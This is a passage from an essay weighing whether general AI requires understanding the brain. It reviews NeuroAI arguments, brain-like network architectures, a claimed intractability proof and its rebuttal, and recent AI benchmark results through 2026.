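Chomsky comes closer to an argument about what machines can do when he discusses infants. A newborn somehow picks out language from the sounds around it. An ape that hears the same sounds doesn't, although Chomsky thinks it can do roughly the same statistics. He concludes that infants start with machinery tuned to language. Even if he is right, this is a claim about how children learn. Language models have since learned fluent grammar from text, though they needed far more of it than a child hears. For grammar, at least, engineers could make up for missing innate machinery with data.

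His memories of MIT provide a better reason for engineers to care about science. In the 1950s, he says, engineering students learned practical tricks, such as how to build a circuit. By the 1960s they all learned the same basic science and mathematics, partly because technology was changing so fast that the current tricks would soon be useless. AI engineers who rely on trial and error may likewise find that their methods stop improving and that they have no theory to help them decide what to try next.

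### Romero's missing "neurodynamics"

Alberto Romero, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* (2022) that building general AI depends on understanding the brain. He points out that the units in today's artificial networks still closely resemble the model neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes their neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Romero cites research suggesting that a real neuron may be about a hundred times more complex than an artificial one, and asks how anyone can reach intelligence from such unrealistic foundations.

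If real neurons differ from artificial units only in complexity, engineers can use a hundred units for each neuron, which makes the machine larger but not impossible. Romero's more interesting argument answers the objection that AI needn't copy the brain, just as aircraft don't flap their wings. He writes that engineers could depart from birds because they had aerodynamics, which governs birds and aircraft alike. AI has no "neurodynamics" that covers both brains and machines, and he puts neuroscience and AI where physics was before Galileo and Newton. He thinks AI researchers should stay close to the brain until somebody finds such a theory.

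Romero concedes that people could in theory succeed without these foundations, but thinks it would make no sense to try. However, some technologies have worked before anyone had a theory of them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot began the theory of heat engines in 1824. Carnot developed his theory partly by studying existing engines.

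A theory of intelligence might also come from outside neuroscience. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) argues that a lack of theory, not a lack of data, is holding general AI back. The theory it calls for would apply to both biological and artificial systems, and its formal definitions concern knowledge and learning in general. Someone could therefore agree that AI needs a theory and still see no reason to wait for an account of neurons.

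Engineers have also had a partial substitute for a theory. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error, L, falls in a regular way as the computing used to train it, C, increases:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. A company could use this rule to estimate what a larger model would gain before paying for it. The rule gave people a reason to expect returns from simply adding data and computing power, which Romero dismissed as a fool's errand. But like Kepler's third law before Newton, it described a pattern that nobody had fully explained, and it doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at a given error. *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, by the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio and his co-author Buchet, still says, "Modern AI works, but we don't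 know why."

### The NeuroAI programme

Romero was responding to a proposal from 27 researchers, including the neural network pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In that proposal, *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) called for large investments in research that joins neuroscience and AI. They wrote that AI would probably need new inspiration from brains to achieve more natural intelligence.

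They argue mainly from the order in which abilities evolved. Animals have been sensing and moving for more than 500 million years, while abstract thought is probably less than 100,000 years old and depends on those older skills. They infer that most of the work in building general AI is matching what animals can do, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller. In 2022, AI systems could beat anyone at chess, but nobody had built one that could walk to a shelf, fetch the chess set, set up the pieces and play.

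They therefore proposed an embodied Turing test, which a machine passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a particular animal. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers could start with worms and flies and work up to rodents and primates, using data that neuroscientists have already collected on these animals' movements, bodies and neural activity.

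This is a sensible way to improve robots, but the argument about order has been a poor guide to intellectual abilities. Language models became good at mathematics and programming without first acquiring a squirrel's skills. A recently evolved ability may be hard or easy to build, depending on the method and the available data. People have written down an enormous amount of abstract thought, but far less about physical skills such as balancing on a branch.

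Zador and colleagues have a better case on efficiency. They say that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. That is about as much energy as 190 brains, running on 20 watts each, use in 30 years. They suggest that engineers could learn from the way brains use few spikes and tolerate unreliable synapses, some of which transmit only one message in ten. Such lessons could greatly reduce the energy that general AI needs. But a machine can still work if it uses far more energy than a brain, so the difference doesn't show that engineers need these lessons to build general AI.

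They also acknowledge that the greatest challenge will be finding which details of the brain matter to AI and which engineers can ignore. Neuroscience has no list of these details, and training researchers in both subjects is meant to produce one. By 2026, the claim had become more modest. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) says that neuroscience-informed AI could significantly improve the scope and efficiency of AI algorithms. It also observes that neuroscience and AI have both made significant progress in the past few years while remaining only loosely connected, which is hard to reconcile with a strict need for neuroscience.

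Some writers consider what it would take to replicate a person, which is harder than doing a person's intellectual work. *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers* argues that devices would need new kinds of computing to replicate people, and that may be right.

### What AI took from brains

Besides the artificial neuron, Zador and colleagues credit neuroscience with convolutional networks and reinforcement learning. Convolutional networks grew out of Hubel and Wiesel's discovery that cells in the visual cortex respond to simple patterns in small parts of the visual field. Each unit in such a network takes input from a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share the same weights.

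The saving is enormous. Suppose an image has 100 × 100 pixels, and a layer of the network has one unit for each pixel. If every unit receives input from every pixel, the layer has

10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million weights

If each unit takes input only from a 3 × 3 patch and all the units share their weights, the layer has nine weights to learn. A network usually has many such sets of nine, for different patterns, but still far fewer weights than it would have without these restrictions. The design works because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Machine learning researchers call this kind of built-in preference an inductive bias.

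Hubel and Wiesel published their first findings in 1959, but convolutional networks took off only in 2012. Zador and colleagues suggest that poor contact between neuroscience and AI may explain the delay. But Kunihiko Fukushima had built a network on Hubel and Wiesel's ideas by 1980, and LeCun was training similar networks to read handwritten digits by 1989. The network that succeeded in 2012 learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs on two graphics processors. By then, AI researchers had known the idea from neuroscience for more than 30 years and had been waiting mainly for data and computing power.

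The next large advance moved further from the brain. According to The Transmitter, recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves as brains do, seemed the best way to process language a decade ago. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which has no such feedback. A transformer instead lets each word draw information from other words through a mechanism called attention. The network gives every other word a relevance score, s, and converts the scores into weights:

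weight of word i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(s) over all the words

If a transformer's attention mechanism gives three words scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of the information comes from the first word. Zador and colleagues say that attention in the brain loosely inspired this mechanism, while The Transmitter describes transformers as notably unlike brains. Both can be right, because the mechanism borrows little more than the idea of concentrating on what is relevant. Engineers adopted transformers largely because they can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors, while a recurrent network has to process them one at a time.

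Ideas have also travelled from AI to neuroscience. Psychologists' work on animal learning helped to inspire reinforcement learning, which then gave neuroscientists their theory of dopamine. Infinite Faculty's *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, by the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen, argues that more and richer experience can fundamentally change how a system learns. The best solution to a small laboratory problem may therefore differ from the best solution at full scale. If so, engineers who had waited for neuroscientists to explain how the brain performs small tasks might have ended up with the wrong designs.

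### Whether better models are more like brains

Engineers may have built brain-like systems without intending to. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared many artificial networks with recordings from monkeys' brains. The better a network recognised objects, the better its internal activity predicted the responses of cells in a late stage of the visual system. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting people's brain activity as they read or listened.

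These results suggest that a hard task may have only a few good solutions, and that engineers can arrive at some of the brain's solutions without looking for them. Later work weakened that conclusion. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that as networks improved further at recognising objects, they became worse at predicting the activity of the monkeys' cells. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed data from Schrimpf's study and found that, for people reading short passages, sentence length, sentence position and fixed representations of individual words explained most of the match between trained language models and brains. The models' handling of context, which makes them powerful, explained only a little of it.

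*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard. A model would have to behave like a person or animal, and its internal activity would have to resemble a brain's as closely as one brain's activity resembles another's. For example, if recordings from one brain predict another's with a correlation of 0.6, a model should reach about 0.6 too. This is a good test for scientists who want models of the brain, but engineers have no obvious need to pass it. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* points out that a machine can be human-like at one of Marr's levels and not at the others, and could reach human-like judgements through entirely non-human representations.

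Olivia Guest and a co-author examine what researchers can infer from matches between models and brains, and worry about models that no longer meaningfully connect theory with data. Two systems can produce similar activity for different reasons, so a good match doesn't show that a model works as the brain does. A poor match is equally weak evidence that a machine lacks an ability, and the machine's performance on the task is much better evidence.

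### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

Some cognitive scientists think they have a mathematical proof that current methods cannot reach human-like cognition. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking may be a form of computation, but argue that building a human-like mind by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time it takes becomes impractically long as situations become more complex. For example, if a method's running time doubles with every binary digit needed to describe a situation, a computer that takes one second for 60 digits will take about 35,000 years for 100.

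They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in s. If people might respond in two of eight possible ways, random guessing gives human-like behaviour 25% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program needs to beat guessing by only a small margin, ε, and her method needs to find such a program only with reasonable probability.

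The proof connects Dr Ingenia's task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which someone receives examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers. They must decide whether some short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown that this problem is intractable. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new questions. If that program beat chance, she would know that a perfect program existed, and if it didn't, she would know that one probably didn't exist. She would have solved an intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her method cannot exist. They call any AI systems that people build in the next few decades "decoys", which may seem human-like in casual tests but will fail rigorous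 ones.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in the argument. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on data about human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of these sources have nothing in common with human behaviour, such as one that generates its answers with a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. A method could learn from human data and fail on those examples, in which case there is no contradiction.

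Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that computers can learn. Applied to the correct labels for photographs instead of human behaviour, the same steps would show that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, the collection used in the 2012 breakthrough, or even to tell bright images from dark ones. Computers can learn these tasks because the data have structure and engineers chose methods with a suitable inductive bias. Human behaviour is structured too. For instance, records of chess games follow the rules of chess.

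The proof could perhaps be repaired, for example by pointing out that people can carry out complicated algorithms. Guerzhoy answers that they usually do so with pen and paper, and that a learner that saw the intermediate steps might have a much easier task. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, but nobody has proved that it isn't. Even a valid proof would concern machines that behave like people, and a chess program, for example, can win without choosing the moves that people choose.

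Children are evidence that human abilities can be learned in a reasonable time, at least by a learner with the right starting point. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that starting point. If AI engineers need something like it and cannot find it on their own, neuroscience could be valuable.

### Copying the learner instead of the adult

In 1950 Turing estimated that sixty programmers would need about fifty years to write a program for an adult mind by hand. He suggested instead writing a simpler program for a child's mind and educating it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, uses evidence from neuroscience to defend a modern version of this idea.

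Byrnes's central hypothesis is that more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch. At first these parts produce signals that are useless to the animal, and a learning algorithm makes the signals useful over the animal's lifetime. The remaining parts, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contain innate circuits that control basic behaviour and supply the drives that guide learning. Genes still determine the cortex's learning rules, its broad wiring and how these vary between areas, so Byrnes doesn't consider it a blank slate.

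Kurzweil pointed out that the genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one by one, so the brain plausibly develops from a simple starting point. Byrnes adds that people invented farming, science and computers with a single brain design that did not evolve for any of them, which suggests that the brain has a general method of learning.

Artificial networks show how much simpler a learning algorithm can be than its result. Training by gradient descent repeats one small step for every weight, w:

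w → w − η (dE/dw)

E is the network's error, dE/dw measures how much the error changes when the weight w changes, and η sets the size of the step. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and its developers never had to work out the value of each one themselves. If Byrnes is right, engineers who knew the brain's learning algorithm could likewise build a system with the brain's abilities, without knowing how an adult brain recognises a face or proves a theorem.

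This would greatly reduce what AI needs from neuroscience, but would not eliminate it. Nobody yet knows the brain's learning algorithm, and neuroscientists still dispute even the role of dopamine. It is also hard to tell what a brain has learned and what it started with. Some cells in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at particular angles before an animal has seen anything. This selectivity looks innate, but the cells may be learning it from waves of activity that the retina generates before the eyes open, since blocking those waves badly disrupts the visual cortex. To confirm the hypothesis, somebody would have to identify the algorithm in the brain's circuits or build a system that learns what people learn.

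Byrnes expects to see such a system. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira says Byrnes thinks that language models will stop improving before they become truly dangerous, and that the real threat will come from brain-like AI based on actor-critic reinforcement learning, where one part chooses actions and another predicts how much reward will follow. But Byrnes allows that researchers might reinvent the brain's algorithms instead of reverse-engineering them. If they did, general AI could closely resemble the brain and still owe little to neuroscience.

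### The record to October 2026

Romero, Zador and colleagues, and van Rooij and colleagues all expected existing methods to run into serious limits. In 2022, Zador and colleagues stressed inflexibility as one weakness, noting that a program that had mastered a video game could fail badly if the game's rules changed slightly. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, measures a similar kind of flexibility. It puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve, and gives no instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting.

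When the ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. On 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the test in the same way. It scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing what information the model keeps available. The lower score is fairer to compare with other companies' scores. The foundation said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is general AI. A test of unfamiliar games covers only part of what people can do, and a system could master it and still fail at long or poorly defined work.

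Research mathematics tests AI differently, because there may be no known answer to copy. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In 2026 an AI system disproved the conjecture. Computational Complexity (2026), a theoretical computer science blog, calls the result impressive but points out that for every AI proof there are hundreds of problems on which people have tried AI without progress. Its author doesn't expect a person or a machine to settle P versus NP, the field's most famous open problem, in his lifetime. These limits are a good reason not to judge AI by its successes alone, though human mathematicians haven't settled P versus NP either.

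*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) rejects rising test scores as evidence, arguing that prominent benchmarks contain flawed questions, that training data includes the answers, and that companies optimise their systems for the tests. These problems are real and justify discounting many scores. They explain less about the Erdős result, because no training data could have contained a disproof that nobody had found. Guerzhoy (2026) traces doubts about machines back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's proposed computer had no pretensions "to originate anything". The claim that machines cannot originate anything has become much harder to defend.

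Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that in September LeCun called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He favours systems that learn how the physical world works, largely from video. Although he signed the NeuroAI proposal, his objection to language models is about what machines should learn and how, and engineers could test his alternative without another discovery about neurons.

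AI systems now do a wide range of intellectual work using a few old ideas from brains, even though neuroscience is not mature. Since people disagree about whether anyone has built general AI, we can't rule out that the last part of the task requires something we can learn only by studying brains. If language models stopped improving despite much more computing and data, and progress resumed only when researchers copied a newly discovered feature of the brain, that would be good evidence that building general AI depends on understanding the brain. Progress has not stopped like this in the two years since van Rooij and colleagues published their proof.
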